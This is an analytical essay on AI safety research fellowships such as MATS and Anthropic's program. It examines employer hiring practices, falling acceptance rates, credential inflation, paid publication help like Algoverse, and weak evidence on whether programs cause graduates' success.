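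OpenAI (2026) presents its new fellowship mainly as support for outside researchers. The pilot runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, and fellows are expected to produce substantial research, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They work with OpenAI mentors but have no access to internal systems, and the announcement doesn't mention jobs. OpenAI may well hire fellows who impress their mentors, but applicants can't count on it.

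Admission to these trials is much more selective than the trials themselves. If Anthropic hired 35 per cent of its 32 fellows from autumn 2025, close to its overall rate, that would be 11 people. It would then have turned down at most 21 people after four months of observation, compared with nearly 2,000 at admission. Anthropic says it cares much more about the ability to do research than about credentials, and that fellows don't need a PhD, earlier machine-learning experience or published papers. But applicants who are wrongly rejected don't get the four months in which a supervisor could have noticed the mistake.

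MATS does part of this selection for employers. Mentors pick their own fellows, but according to MATS, only about 600 applicants on the empirical track passed the central review in summer 2026 and could apply to them. A mentor who later hires one of their fellows may feel that they relied entirely on their own judgement, even though MATS's criteria had already narrowed the pool. This seems to be the main way employers let admissions teams filter for them, and it can happen even if no one is impressed by the MATS name.

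It is unclear how often supervisors hire their own fellows. Constellation lists employers as different as OpenAI, METR and the UK AI Security Institute for the first Astra cohort. Presumably some of these fellows were hired by their supervisors and others by people who didn't know them.

A fellowship also tests only part of what some jobs involve. Anthropic's fellows mainly use outside infrastructure, such as open-source models. The leading AI companies treat safety research and building safety measures into products as separate jobs. Engineers who build safety measures into products have to make a model give fewer harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions. MATS found that people can't learn this outside the companies, so the companies largely fill these posts with engineers they already employ. Former fellows have a better chance at research posts, especially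 if they specialize in an area such as evaluating language models.

Employers disagree about how long a trial should be. Some told MATS they wanted more time to watch people work. Others suggested four-week trials purely for hiring, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. A fellowship of three or four months is a compromise between the two, and fellows also have to produce a paper in that time.

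### What job advertisements ask for

Job advertisements are a more direct check on whether employers require a program, and recent ones suggest that they generally don't. The clearest mention of a program is in *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advertisement for the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) model transparency team that was online in May 2026. For research scientists, it lists training or mentorship in technical AI safety, "such as through the MATS program or similar", as a useful signal. Experience of alignment evaluations or interpretability is on the same list, and AISI doesn't expect candidates to have everything on it. So AISI favours people who have done such a program, but someone with relevant research and no fellowship has other ways to qualify. Another AISI advertisement, *Research Scientist*, includes research experience in AI safety, evaluations, interpretability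 or control among the desirable skills.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their developers, did not mention any AI safety course or fellowship in its job posting *Research Scientist/Engineer (Evaluations)* (2026). It asked for strong Python skills, data analysis and clear writing, and welcomed self-taught candidates. In its posting *Senior Research Engineer*, the research non-profit FAR.AI accepts earlier jobs and open-source contributions as evidence of engineering experience. King's College London asks for a PhD and a strong publication record in *Postdoctoral Research Associate/Fellow*, its posting for a job in technical AI safety.

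Even MATS doesn't require its own research managers to have done a fellowship. *Research Manager*, its listing for roles starting in January 2027, asks for two to five years of experience in areas such as project management, research or mentoring, and familiarity with the basic ideas behind catastrophic AI risk, which a candidate could get from reading. But the earlier set of 2026 interviews found that organisations do recruit research managers from past fellowship cohorts, so advertised requirements may not fully reflect whom employers hire. ARENA graduates have a more obvious advantage in teaching. *Help support the next generation of AI safety talent* advertises for teaching assistants on a fellowship based on ARENA's curriculum, which they have already completed.

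An employer can favour program alumni without naming a program. In a research advertisement from early 2026, Anthropic looked for some experience with empirical AI research projects and some familiarity with technical safety research. A fellowship provides both within a few months. A doctoral student might get them in a university laboratory, but a program may be the only practical way for a software engineer at a bank to get them. Advertisements also don't show how recruiters sort applications.

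### Managers, operators and people in mid-career

A research fellowship can help people get jobs that involve little research. Clay, who had collected the LinkedIn data on fellows, described two hypothetical applicants for a senior job managing people. One did MATS, became a safety researcher and rose to research manager. The other took an MBA, managed people at a technology company, discovered AI safety in mid-career, and perhaps started a local group. Clay argued that many employers would see the MATS alumnus as more committed to the cause, even though MATS is an ordinary step in a research career and the other applicant had made an effort in their own time. Researchers also have more programs to choose from. In 2025, Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, of which only three were for people who didn't want to do research. None of those three accepted more than 2 per cent of applicants.

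One reader with a lot of hiring experience would also have chosen the researcher, but for a different reason. They thought they could train a researcher to be an adequate manager, but couldn't teach someone with an MBA enough technical understanding to set priorities. They considered the bar for commitment low, and could think of four people they had hired who looked less committed than either of Clay's applicants. But they conceded that MATS alumni have another advantage, because people in the field know what MATS is and what doing well there looks like. They thought two or three of those four hires could easily not have been hired if the person reading their résumés hadn't recognised what made them stand out.

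Recruiters' familiarity with some credentials and not others seems a more likely source of unfairness than a strict test of commitment, and it can have this effect even if nobody thinks especially highly of MATS. A recruiter who has met 30 MATS alumni has a good idea what to expect of the next one, but may not know what to make of ten years at a regional health authority. Three organisations in the 2026 interviews said they found credentials from outside the field hard to read, and nine candidates said they didn't know which signals mattered. One person with a decade in product development was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could tell them what kind of project would count. Several people had told a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, though much of the worker's career had involved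 tackling new problems with too little information.

Completing a program doesn't reliably get mid-career people into the field. Alumni of programs for career changers told interviewers that a fair number of people in their cohorts, some with deep experience in technology or finance, had decided the field was closed to them and gone elsewhere. Of the 18 career changers interviewed, seven could no longer justify the effort, and five had started building something of their own. However, most of the 18 volunteered after reading an article about problems with hiring in the field, and people who had moved across easily had less reason to do so. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking.

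By contrast, the organisers of a 2026 training residency for generalists say that a post outside research often attracts hundreds of applications, of which at most five come from people with strong commitment, meaningful knowledge of AI safety and general competence. They accept that an experienced accountant or lawyer can do well without knowing the field, but think that someone who manages programs or looks for talent can't, because they need to recognise opportunities that an outsider would miss. The organisers too have an interest in the answer, since a shortage of suitable applicants is a good reason to start a residency.

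Other employers think outsiders can learn what they need quickly. In the earlier round of interviews, one organisation had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. Several of the leaders who answered 80,000 Hours would presumably agree, since they thought a course could be enough. Perhaps employers want applicants to have this context already, even though it is quick to acquire. In that case, a free course is an easy way for a manager to get past the first screening, and an employer who rejects an excellent manager for lacking a few weeks' reading is making a serious mistake.

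For operations roles, most employers in the earlier interviews relied mainly on a practical work test. The participant who had done the most hiring said non-profit experience was the best sign of a good candidate, ahead of AI safety experience. A candidate can do well on the test or have non-profit experience without having done a program, but must pass the first screening to be offered the test.

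### The employers' case for caution

Employers have reasons besides the shortage of supervisors to be careful about hiring. The organisations that BlueDot spoke to had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match the salaries of large technology companies, so they wanted people with a motive other than pay. One of Clay's readers also pointed out that poor operations work can be quite bad for the whole organisation, whereas a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time.

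Written applications have also become less reliable. Recruiters in the 2026 interviews described résumés that fitted the job description too closely to be genuine, and one had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. A recruiter can easily check whether someone did MATS, so language models may have made the credential more useful.

Some employers hire very cautiously. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, for a job managing a small team. Some employers openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a wrong hire, although many people in the field believe there is little time to make AI safe. A reader with a background in regulated financial services wrote that firms there accept wrong hires as a normal part of business and worry more about unfilled posts. A bank can absorb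 a bad hire more easily than a team of ten can. But one hiring manager in AI safety routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready for the next stage. With so many good candidates, the benefit of finding the very best one probably doesn't justify months of searching.

Employers who want to avoid hiring mistakes have more reason to test candidates' work than to look at which programs they have completed. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well because they prioritised well and were thorough. A recruiter who filtered the same applications by familiar names might have interviewed only the candidates who did badly.

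## Are the credentials losing value as more people hold them?

In *The Diploma Disease* (1976), the sociologist Ronald Dore described a bus company that hires conductors with a junior secondary certificate and clerks with a senior one. Once there are more people with senior certificates than clerks' jobs, some apply to be conductors, and the company prefers them. Soon every new conductor has a senior certificate, although selling tickets is no harder than before. In *The Credential Society* (1979), the sociologist Randall Collins argued that people in the United States learned most of their skills at work, and that more technical jobs explained only a small part of the rise in the schooling employers asked for. He attributed much of the rest to competition for good jobs, in which credentials lost value as more people earned them.

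AI safety programs would fit this pattern if the number of people with a credential grew faster than the number of openings, the same place became harder to get, and the work didn't become more demanding. The last condition matters because harder work may justify higher requirements.

As more people hold a credential, it can become less valuable to its holders and harder to do without, even if selectors can infer as much from it as before. In an invented example, 100 people apply for a job and the employer interviews ten, starting with those who have done a well-known fellowship. If five applicants have done it, all five get an interview, and the other 95 compete for the remaining five places. If 40 have done it, only one in four of them gets an interview, and applicants without it get none.

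The 40 fellows may be as good as the five were. But if the program grew by admitting weaker people, or started selecting for the wrong things, employers can also infer less from its name on a CV. People who complain that credentials are losing value may mean either problem, and the evidence for each is different.

### Graduates and openings

The number of people with a fellowship on their CV is growing. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes a round of 31 fellows and seven mentors. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports 63 fellows and 20 mentors, and MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS is also moving to three rounds a year, which at 120 fellows each would add 360 alumni a year, not far short of the 446 that MATS claimed in total when readers were discussing Clay's data.

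Over the same period, MATS went from more than four fellows per mentor to almost one. Mentors should now know their fellows better, but a mentor who has supervised only one or two people can't tell an employer how a fellow compares with twenty others.

Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships across the field this year. Żurek doesn't list the programs included, so it is unclear how many of these people worked part-time and how many full-time. The mix matters because SPAR, a part-time program, accepted about 300 people in a single round in 2025, roughly three times as many as MATS, which is full-time.

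There seems to be no matching count of openings. Żurek would like someone to publish a reliable estimate of how many people work full-time on AI safety in 2026; the last good one Żurek found dates from 2023. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS estimated that the number of people deployed in AI safety research grows by 25 per cent a year. At that rate, the field would need 8,000 to 10,000 researchers to create the 2,000 to 2,500 new posts needed to absorb this year's graduates.

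The real field is almost certainly much smaller. Estimates from around 2023 were in the hundreds. Even if the field had 1,000 researchers that year and grew by 25 per cent a year, it would have just under 2,000 in 2026 and add nearly 500 posts over the following year, or one for every four or five graduates. Some graduates won't need a new post because they are students, already have research jobs, will replace people who leave, or will do another fellowship. But if only half of them wanted a job straight away, there would still be at least two for every new post.

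This is a rough calculation. Kidd doesn't explain where the 25 per cent comes from and describes the post as "a lot of hot takes". The calculation also seems to conflict with MATS's report that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, a share that would be hard to reach if there were four graduates for every job. However, those alumni looked for work when there were fewer graduates, and they came from one of the most prestigious programs. Żurek doubts that the share is much above 80 per cent for fellowships in general and sees several reasons it could be lower, particularly for short or remote ones.

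Interest in getting the credential is growing faster than the number of people doing the work, though the current size of the gap is less clear. Kidd put the growth in applications to MATS at 80 per cent a year. By MATS's own counts of completed applications, growth was about 37 per cent a year between summer 2024 and summer 2026, which is still faster than the 25 per cent a year for people doing the work.

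Crowding also depends on the kind of work. Żurek found that nearly half the positions at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills, while very few programs train people for them. Research managers and senior operations staff are scarce too. A junior researcher with a fellowship competes with many others who have the same credential, but someone who can secure a data centre may have hardly any rivals and has no comparable credential to earn.

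### What falling acceptance rates show

MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, the first round with open applications. Kidd put the summer 2025 rate at 4.3 per cent of people who entered the first stage, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage. In another comment, Kidd gave a rate of about 15 per cent, probably for a round between those two. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives a rate of 5.7 per cent for summer 2026, or 126 offers for 2,203 applications.

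Whether the acceptance rate rose or fell between 2025 and 2026 depends on which 2025 figure one uses. The 2026 figure counts everyone who completed the first form, so the 2025 figure of 4.3 per cent is probably the closer comparison, and getting in may have become slightly easier. Comparing completed applications with the number of fellows also shows the trend. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives completed applications for five rounds. For four of them, MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives the number of ratings from mentors, which should be close to the number of fellows.

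| Round | Completed applications | Mentor ratings or offers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 95 ratings | 8.0% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 76 ratings | 8.7% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 106 ratings | 7.3% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 93 ratings | 7.2% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 126 offers | 5.7% |

The ratio for summer 2025 matches Kidd's 7 per cent, and yeedrag had heard a rate of 8 per cent for winter 2026, so the method seems to work reasonably well. Most of the fall from 33 per cent had apparently happened by summer 2024, and the ratio then barely changed for four rounds. The lower figure for summer 2026 may partly reflect the new admissions process, which made applications less work to complete.

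If all 31 fellows in summer 2022 came through open applications, MATS had about 94 applicants that year. Places have since increased fourfold and applications more than twentyfold. Better pay doesn't explain the rise in applications, because MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour in winter 2023–24 (about $5,200 a month for a 40-hour week) and offered $5,000 a month for autumn 2026.

Anthropic's fellowship has the lowest known acceptance rate, with 32 participants from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025. The program was still new, so this rate can't show a trend. Acceptance rates are also a poor measure of entry requirements. The fellowship attracts many applicants because it is paid, at a famous company, and open to almost anyone. If Anthropic started requiring a doctorate, many people would stop applying and the acceptance rate would probably rise, even though the fellowship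 would be harder for most people to get into.

Acceptance rates also fall when each person applies to more programs. Suppose five programs have 100 places each, and 1,000 people apply to one program each, with 200 applying to each program. Every program accepts 50 per cent of its applicants. If the same 1,000 people apply to all five programs the next year, each program receives 1,000 applications and accepts 10 per cent of them. There are still 500 places for 1,000 people, so if nobody takes two places, the average applicant's chance of getting in somewhere is still 50 per cent.

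Programs often want the same people, so the strongest applicants get several offers and others get none. But people also apply widely. yeedrag applied to at least six programs in one season and so counts in the acceptance rates of all six. The MATS application alone took 22 hours: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular streams, two on a coding test and three on a work test. yeedrag still recommended putting effort into the general form, because most fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can reuse their polished answers. Later applications therefore take much less time than the first, which encourages people to send more of them. Pivotal has since shortened its main form so that most people can finish it in under an hour.

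To tell whether it has become harder to get into any fellowship at all, we would need to know how many different people apply each year and how many of them get at least one offer. Programs could work this out by comparing their applicant lists, but none seems to have published the result.

Some organisers think competition has been fairly stable. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and its rough guess is that acceptance rates across AI safety programs stayed largely constant over about two years because places grew along with interest. On this view, the best applicants have become more exceptional, but the last person admitted is about as good as before. The MATS figures from summer 2024 to winter 2026 fit this well. But Pivotal was encouraging people to apply when it offered this guess, and an applicant in the same discussion had the impression that fellowships were getting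 more competitive every year.

Low acceptance rates can also reflect a fixed standard that few applicants meet. Żurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though many accept less than 3 per cent of applicants. If those programs had twice as many places, they might admit hardly anyone else. But *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, the 2026 study of rejection letters that produced the readiness grid, describes near misses who would have been a good fit but were turned away for lack of room. At MATS in summer 2026, 63 of the 189 people ranked by at least one stream went on the waiting list instead of getting an offer. Dore's bus company is more like these full programs than a fellowship with empty places, because in a full program each improvement in the pool pushes out someone who would previously have got in.

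The best evidence of rising requirements would be a record of what successful applicants in each round had already done. The roadmap's claim that the median person in a top fellowship has a first-author conference paper is anecdotal, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Among MATS applicants, the share with doctorates rose from 20 to 28 per cent between summer 2024 and winter 2026, and the share with only a bachelor's degree fell from 44 to 35 per cent. The unsigned commentary says applicants are instead becoming less formally credentialed, perhaps because the doctoral share drops to 8 per cent in summer 2026. But the categories for that round add up to only 75 per cent, so the drop probably comes from a change in the form or an error in the data. If the earlier rise is real, a graduate without a doctorate now competes against more people who have one.

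### Have MATS fellows got better or worse?

Kidd's post led to a long argument about whether MATS still selects the right people. Kidd wanted the field to grow quickly and did not expect growth to lower its quality, because programs such as ARENA and MATS could keep their standards high whoever applied. A critic who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, thought this was naive. The critic argued that people who feel wrongly excluded keep trying and learn to look like good candidates. They may also work to weaken the standards that keep them out, much as pressure from students and staff has led to grade inflation at elite universities.

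Kidd replied that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years, and that rejected applicants had put little pressure on MATS to lower it. The critic was astonished, and thought it was obvious that the median participant had got worse over several rounds. They said that by the end of a round, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival, but conceded that these fellows might be better machine-learning researchers than earlier ones.

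Kidd and the critic judged fellows by different measures. Kidd cited acceptance rates, coding test scores, mentor ratings and the jobs fellows later got, while the critic relied on conversations about AI strategy and whether Lightcone would want to hire them. Kidd thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong but agreed that the average fellow now spends much more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than three years earlier. Kidd considers this change good.

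The falling acceptance rate is only weak support for Kidd's argument because, as the critic pointed out, people who worry that applicants are learning to game admissions already assume that more people are applying. Kidd replied that the rate was not meant to settle the matter by itself. MATS has also become more selective about mentors, accepting all who applied in summer 2022 and 27 per cent for winter 2026. That is evidence about fellows only if the committee that picks mentors has good judgement.

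Mentors' ratings are more relevant, and Kidd said they had consistently increased. In the last three rounds to finish before the exchange, from summer 2024 to summer 2025, the published averages were 7.20, 7.34 and 7.16 out of 10. The average rose to 7.52 in the next round, and the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25 to 40 per cent. MATS calls the ratings "remarkably stable". Kidd may have had older rounds in mind, but these figures show neither a steady rise nor the decline the critic described.

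The critic suspected that the ratings reflected a change in mentors, more of whom were looking only for machine-learning skill, and wanted to see each mentor's ratings over time. Kidd accepted that this was basically right, since mentors have come to care more about carrying out research well and less about strategic knowledge. But each rating averages scores for skill in the subject, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission, so a fellow who had never thought about the risk should lose marks on the last two. Yet MATS found that all four scores mostly move together, as if mentors scored everything from one overall impression. A brilliant engineer may therefore get a good score for AI safety knowledge without having much.

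Improvement on the coding test is weaker evidence still. In MATS's analysis of three rounds, the test predicted admission quite well: a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78 per cent of the time. But among fellows, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings, perhaps partly because nearly all fellows had done well on the test and their scores varied little. Still, MATS's average score could rise every year without the programme getting better researchers.

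One participant who attended both the fourth and eighth rounds thought the eighth, in summer 2025, had fewer very impressive people but also fewer very incompetent ones, and guessed that quality had gone down slightly overall. Some people in the eighth round seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it, and a significant minority appeared to have pre-ordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book on the subject. This is only one person's impression, but it is more moderate than the critic's and suggests how both sides could be partly right. Selecting more strictly on academic record, coding and machine-learning experience might remove the weakest applicants along with some unusual ones who would have been excellent.

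Another commenter offered an explanation that doesn't depend on programs selecting badly. The first rounds could draw on people who had cared about AI safety for years. Most of those people have now applied, so later and larger rounds contain more newcomers. A MATS place was good evidence of long-standing interest in the field in 2022, because few other people had heard of the program, but it is weaker evidence in 2026.

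Prestige also weakens the credential. The participant who attended twice thought that some people now apply because MATS looks good on an application for a PhD or a well-paid job at an AI company. Under Spence's condition, a credential signals commitment only if uncommitted people find it too burdensome to get. A paid summer with a possible job at the end isn't a burden for them. The more useful MATS becomes for a machine-learning career, the less an employer can learn about someone's motives from their participation.

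MATS seems to take this concern seriously. Its planning for autumn 2026 included work on applicants' motives, and it cites a memo in which Chris Ackerman argues for stricter filtering by motive. MATS also tries to identify people who understand the field by asking applicants to rank AI risks, a question that predicted selection better than past involvement did. The question could become less useful if applicants learn which ranking MATS prefers. Employers who want an engineer can probably rely on a recent MATS place about as much as on an older one, but those who care whether a candidate understands the risk would do better to ask the candidate about it.

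### Has the work become harder?

In Collins's account, employers ask for more schooling even though the work has changed little. In AI safety, the work may have changed, because language models can now do much of the routine coding that junior researchers used to do. Like the employers MATS interviewed in late 2025, Żurek concluded in 2026 that AI was shifting demand towards senior people and that the need for junior ones would probably keep falling. Żurek relied heavily on Kidd and MATS, and warned readers about it, so these findings are not fully independent.

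Better AI tools can't account for the whole rise in competition. The acceptance rate at MATS had already dropped from a third to less than a tenth by summer 2024, before AI tools could do much of a junior researcher's work unaided. Interest in AI safety probably grew much faster than programs could add places. The acceptance rate has changed much less since then, even though the tools improved most during that period. AI probably didn't start the rise in competition, though it may have changed what selectors look for in recent rounds.

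Which requirements have gone up may also indicate why. If selectors are responding to a change in the work, they should put more weight on judgement and independence and less on things a model can do. If they are responding only to competition, they may add any requirement that narrows a crowded pool, whether or not it is useful. The coding test looks like an example of the second case, since applicants had to do well on it to get into MATS but their scores did little to predict their later performance. The 2026 studies recommend dropping the test or giving it less weight, and MATS had already begun to do so.

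MATS has also introduced a test of research taste, roughly the ability to judge which research ideas are worth pursuing. This skill is closer to what a researcher needs when a model can write the code. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 applicants took the test in summer 2026. Its grades include "Cheated", for people who misused AI tools. So AI may make research taste both more important at work and harder to test.

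Requirements can also rise without applicants having to do more work. An applicant with good AI tools can produce a working experiment and a tidy write-up much faster than someone could in 2022, so a mentor who used to be impressed by one project and now wants two may be asking for no more effort than before. But the higher requirement would disadvantage people who can't afford the best tools, or who spent months on one careful project.

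According to Kidd, MATS has moved from theoretical to empirical research, so a mathematician who would have been a natural choice in 2022 may now need programming experience as well. The same shift may have made it easier for software engineers to get in. Kidd also expects that mentors could start to value strategic understanding more again as AI takes over some of the work of running experiments, and that people who can manage others will be in greater demand. If so, the kind of fellows whose absence the critic regretted may come back into favour, but nobody has yet shown that mentors' choices are moving that way.

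On balance, AI safety meets the first of the three conditions fairly clearly, at least for junior researchers. The evidence that places became harder to get is strong for 2022 to 2024 but weak afterwards. It is least certain whether the demands of the work have risen as much as the requirements. Employers say the work has become more demanding, but nobody has measured the tasks that junior researchers do from year to year.

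### Paying for a publication record

Nearly all AI safety programs are free, so people can rarely buy a credential outright. But they can pay for help with getting a research paper, and many selectors look for papers. The Algoverse argument, which began under the roadmap, is about this kind of payment.

Algoverse's main program is a 12-week online course for high school and college students, who pay $3,325 each, according to Futurism, which drew on reporting by the *Guardian*. Students are expected to submit work to AI conferences, and many are co-authors on papers by the founder, Kevin Zhu, who claims to have published 113 papers in one year. Farid, who teaches at Berkeley, where Zhu had recently completed a bachelor's degree, wrote that he couldn't carefully read 100 technical papers a year.

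The reader who objected to Algoverse's place in the roadmap said the course offered roughly a 70 per cent chance of publishing at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. If that is right, students pay about $4,750 per publication on average. The reader compared the business to the college admissions prep industry and wondered whether it would lower the quality of the conference.

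Zhu replied that students pay for mentoring, advice and computing power, as they would on a master's degree but on a smaller scale. Many have no realistic way into a university laboratory because they are still at school or attend a college with no well-known AI group. Zhu had noticed at Berkeley that the few research places went disproportionately to students from wealthy backgrounds. Algoverse offers financial aid and has helped students from Egypt, Nepal and Ethiopia. Zhu said reviewers hold its papers to the same standard as everyone else's. Zhu agreed that the flood of submissions is a problem across the field, but called Algoverse's share "a rounding error".

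The reader then counted ten papers with Zhu's name among the 223 at one NeurIPS workshop in 2025, or 4.5 per cent. That is a lot for one person, but it doesn't disprove Zhu's claim about the whole field, since Algoverse's papers may be concentrated in a few workshops. Zhu's point about equal standards is also fair. If reviewers apply the same standard to every paper, a student can pay for help with a paper but not for its acceptance. But a selector usually wants to know what the applicant can do, and a paper with several authors and a paid mentor leaves that unclear, especially if the mentor is supervising dozens of other papers that year.

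Zhu's argument about access has a weakness too. A workshop paper can help a student without connections because most applicants haven't published one. As more students do, through Algoverse or elsewhere, it stops distinguishing them, and mentors may look for a main-conference paper instead. The roadmap already gives workshop papers less credit because they are easier to get accepted. A student with a good university laboratory can probably meet the higher standard more easily than one who relied on a 12-week course, so the students Zhu wants to help could be at a disadvantage again, even after paying for the course.

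None of this applies directly to Algoverse's free AI Safety Fellowship, the program the roadmap lists. The roadmap's author says the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving pays for it. The fellowship began in winter 2025–26, so selectors have had little chance to see how its graduates perform. The reader still thought that doubts about one program should extend to all of the organisation's programs. That seems too harsh on the fellows, who didn't pay for their places, but a selector in a hurry may see only the name Algoverse. Applicants who did the fellowship would be wise to specify on their CVs that it was the free one.

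## Do graduates do well because of the program or because of who was admitted?

A program whose graduates get good jobs may have taught them well, or it may have admitted people who would have got those jobs anyway. An employer reading a CV hardly needs to know which, since a program that only selects good people still tells the employer something about its graduates. But if selection is all it does, there is little reason to send people through it. Employers could get the same information from a list of the people admitted, and fellows and mentors could spend those months on something else.

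Applicants and funders have more reason to care whether graduates do well because of the program or because of who was admitted. An applicant can gain from a place even if the program teaches nothing, as long as it impresses employers. The field gains only if people become more capable, start sooner or end up in jobs that suit them better. Good selection can help match people to jobs. Readers of the 2026 audit of 17 programs pointed out that employers save time when a program has already sorted the applicants. The auditor agreed and suggested measuring the saving by asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

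### What programs publish about their graduates

The auditor, who was new to AI safety, checked what the 17 programs had published about their results. None had published results for a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected. The programs that discussed what would have happened without them had only asked participants. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their figures, two put caveats next to their headline result, and one gave its full cost per outcome. None had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

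Some of the best-known placement figures lack a denominator. BlueDot reports that 25 per cent of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, but it doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted. LASR Labs publishes its 90 per cent figure only in recruitment posts. Talos bases its 70 per cent figure on 58 of 83 alumni, but gives those numbers only in an appeal for donations. The auditor also found organisations whose placement figures differed from one page to another, and attributed this to updates, not dishonesty.

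Even a perfect count doesn't show how many alumni would have reached the same position without the program. If 55 of Talos's 83 alumni would have, the program made the difference for three people. If only 20 would have, it made the difference for 38. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's introductory course, wrote in 2024 that people take such a course because they are already interested in the subject, so the organisers can never know which of the participants' later steps the course caused.

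ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. Its staff say the assessment includes a response rate, an estimate for the alumni who didn't reply, and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good hopes to add a comparison with rejected applicants for its next cohort.

### What MATS alumni report

MATS has published more than most programs. In 2024, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* surveyed alumni of the program's first four rounds, and 72 people, or 46 per cent, replied. Of these, 78 per cent said they were working on AI alignment, 49 per cent in a job or internship and 29 per cent as independent researchers. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 56 said they were doing alignment work. If none of the people who didn't reply were doing alignment work, the true share was 36 per cent, and if all of them were, it was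 90 per cent. People who had left the field probably had less reason to reply.

The auditor assumed that the 30 per cent who said they would have come without a stipend would probably have entered the field anyway. That doesn't quite follow, because wanting a place enough to work unpaid for a summer doesn't show what someone would have done without it. They may have been willing because they couldn't see another way to get a mentor.

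MATS also reports that 78 per cent of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Only 68 per cent had published anything on alignment, so the 78 per cent must be a share of that group, or about 53 per cent of all respondents. The figure also includes people who answered only "possibly", which is weak evidence that the program made the difference. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which a determined person can write without a fellowship.

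Respondents had to judge what would have happened without MATS, and some found it difficult. One who had organised two conferences gave conflicting answers, saying that probably neither would have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had brought them forward by less than six months and by more than six months. In an earlier retrospective, MATS asked fellows how much their technical skills had improved compared with the summer they would otherwise have had, and the average answer was 7.2 out of 10. Rocket and colleagues asked a later cohort how they would otherwise have spent the winter. Fellows can probably say what their plans were, but they can't know how those plans would have turned out.

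The alumni survey from 2025 has similar problems. MATS could match 106 of the replies to a cohort. The table lists between 83 and 100 per cent of respondents in each cohort as working at an AI safety organisation, but the commentary beside it gives the range as 50 to over 80 per cent. The table also lists at least half of every cohort as working at a leading AI company, which means many respondents must appear under both headings. The commentary treats the survey as an upper limit on the program's impact, which seems sensible given who was likely to reply.

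### Speeding people up

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the audit judged MATS against the wrong goal. MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, so it deliberately picks the strongest applicants and gives them whatever they need. It doesn't aim to be the only reason they get hired, although Kidd said it had been for some. He also argued that the best applicants would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option, since a fellowship pays less and carries less prestige than a job at a good safety organisation.

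Speed is a reasonable goal, especially for people who expect very powerful AI within a few years. But judging whether a program speeds people up also requires knowing what would have happened without it. In the 2024 survey, 10 per cent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14 per cent said by one to six months, but these are again people's own guesses.

A comparison group could show whether a program gets people into jobs sooner, if researchers recorded when each person started work. Suppose 70 per cent of fellows and 50 per cent of similar people who weren't admitted had safety jobs after 18 months, and 75 per cent of both groups had one after three years. The program would have brought many people into the field sooner without adding anyone in the long run. Researchers who checked only after three years would miss this effect.

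Kidd also said that better evidence exists. Coefficient Giving, which funds many of these programs, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never released the results, and Kidd expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. Kidd initially doubted that an independent analysis would be any better, because judging research on AI risk takes technical and strategic knowledge that few evaluators have. Other readers objected that measuring impact is a separate skill, and that a funder choosing among grants may not be asking what would have happened without them. Kidd then agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable but thought one would be hard to hire.

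An unpublished evaluation can't help an applicant decide whether to take a place, or help a smaller program learn what works, even though the funder may well have good reasons for its confidence. The auditor noticed that the richest organisations published the fewest details, while AI Safety Camp, which has little money, paid for an outside assessment. Kidd said this was because the camp had struggled to raise funds and the others had no strong incentive to commission one. If so, funders could create that incentive by asking for published results.

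### How well can anyone judge a beginner?

Selection could explain graduates' success most easily if admissions teams were good at spotting future researchers. LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) argues that nobody is very good at this. Its appendix includes ratings from an anonymous senior researcher, who listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021, all already motivated by AI safety. The senior researcher guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, then rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking up what the person had done since.

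The average rating rose by 0.05 on a ten-point scale, and the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37. The small average means only that the researcher had been neither too generous nor too harsh overall. Someone who rated half the people three points too high and the other half three points too low would also have an average change of zero. The standard deviation is a better measure of accuracy, and 1.37 is large when most of the ratings were between 5 and 8. The researcher had originally judged the two people who now seemed most promising to be "somewhat above average" and "below average".

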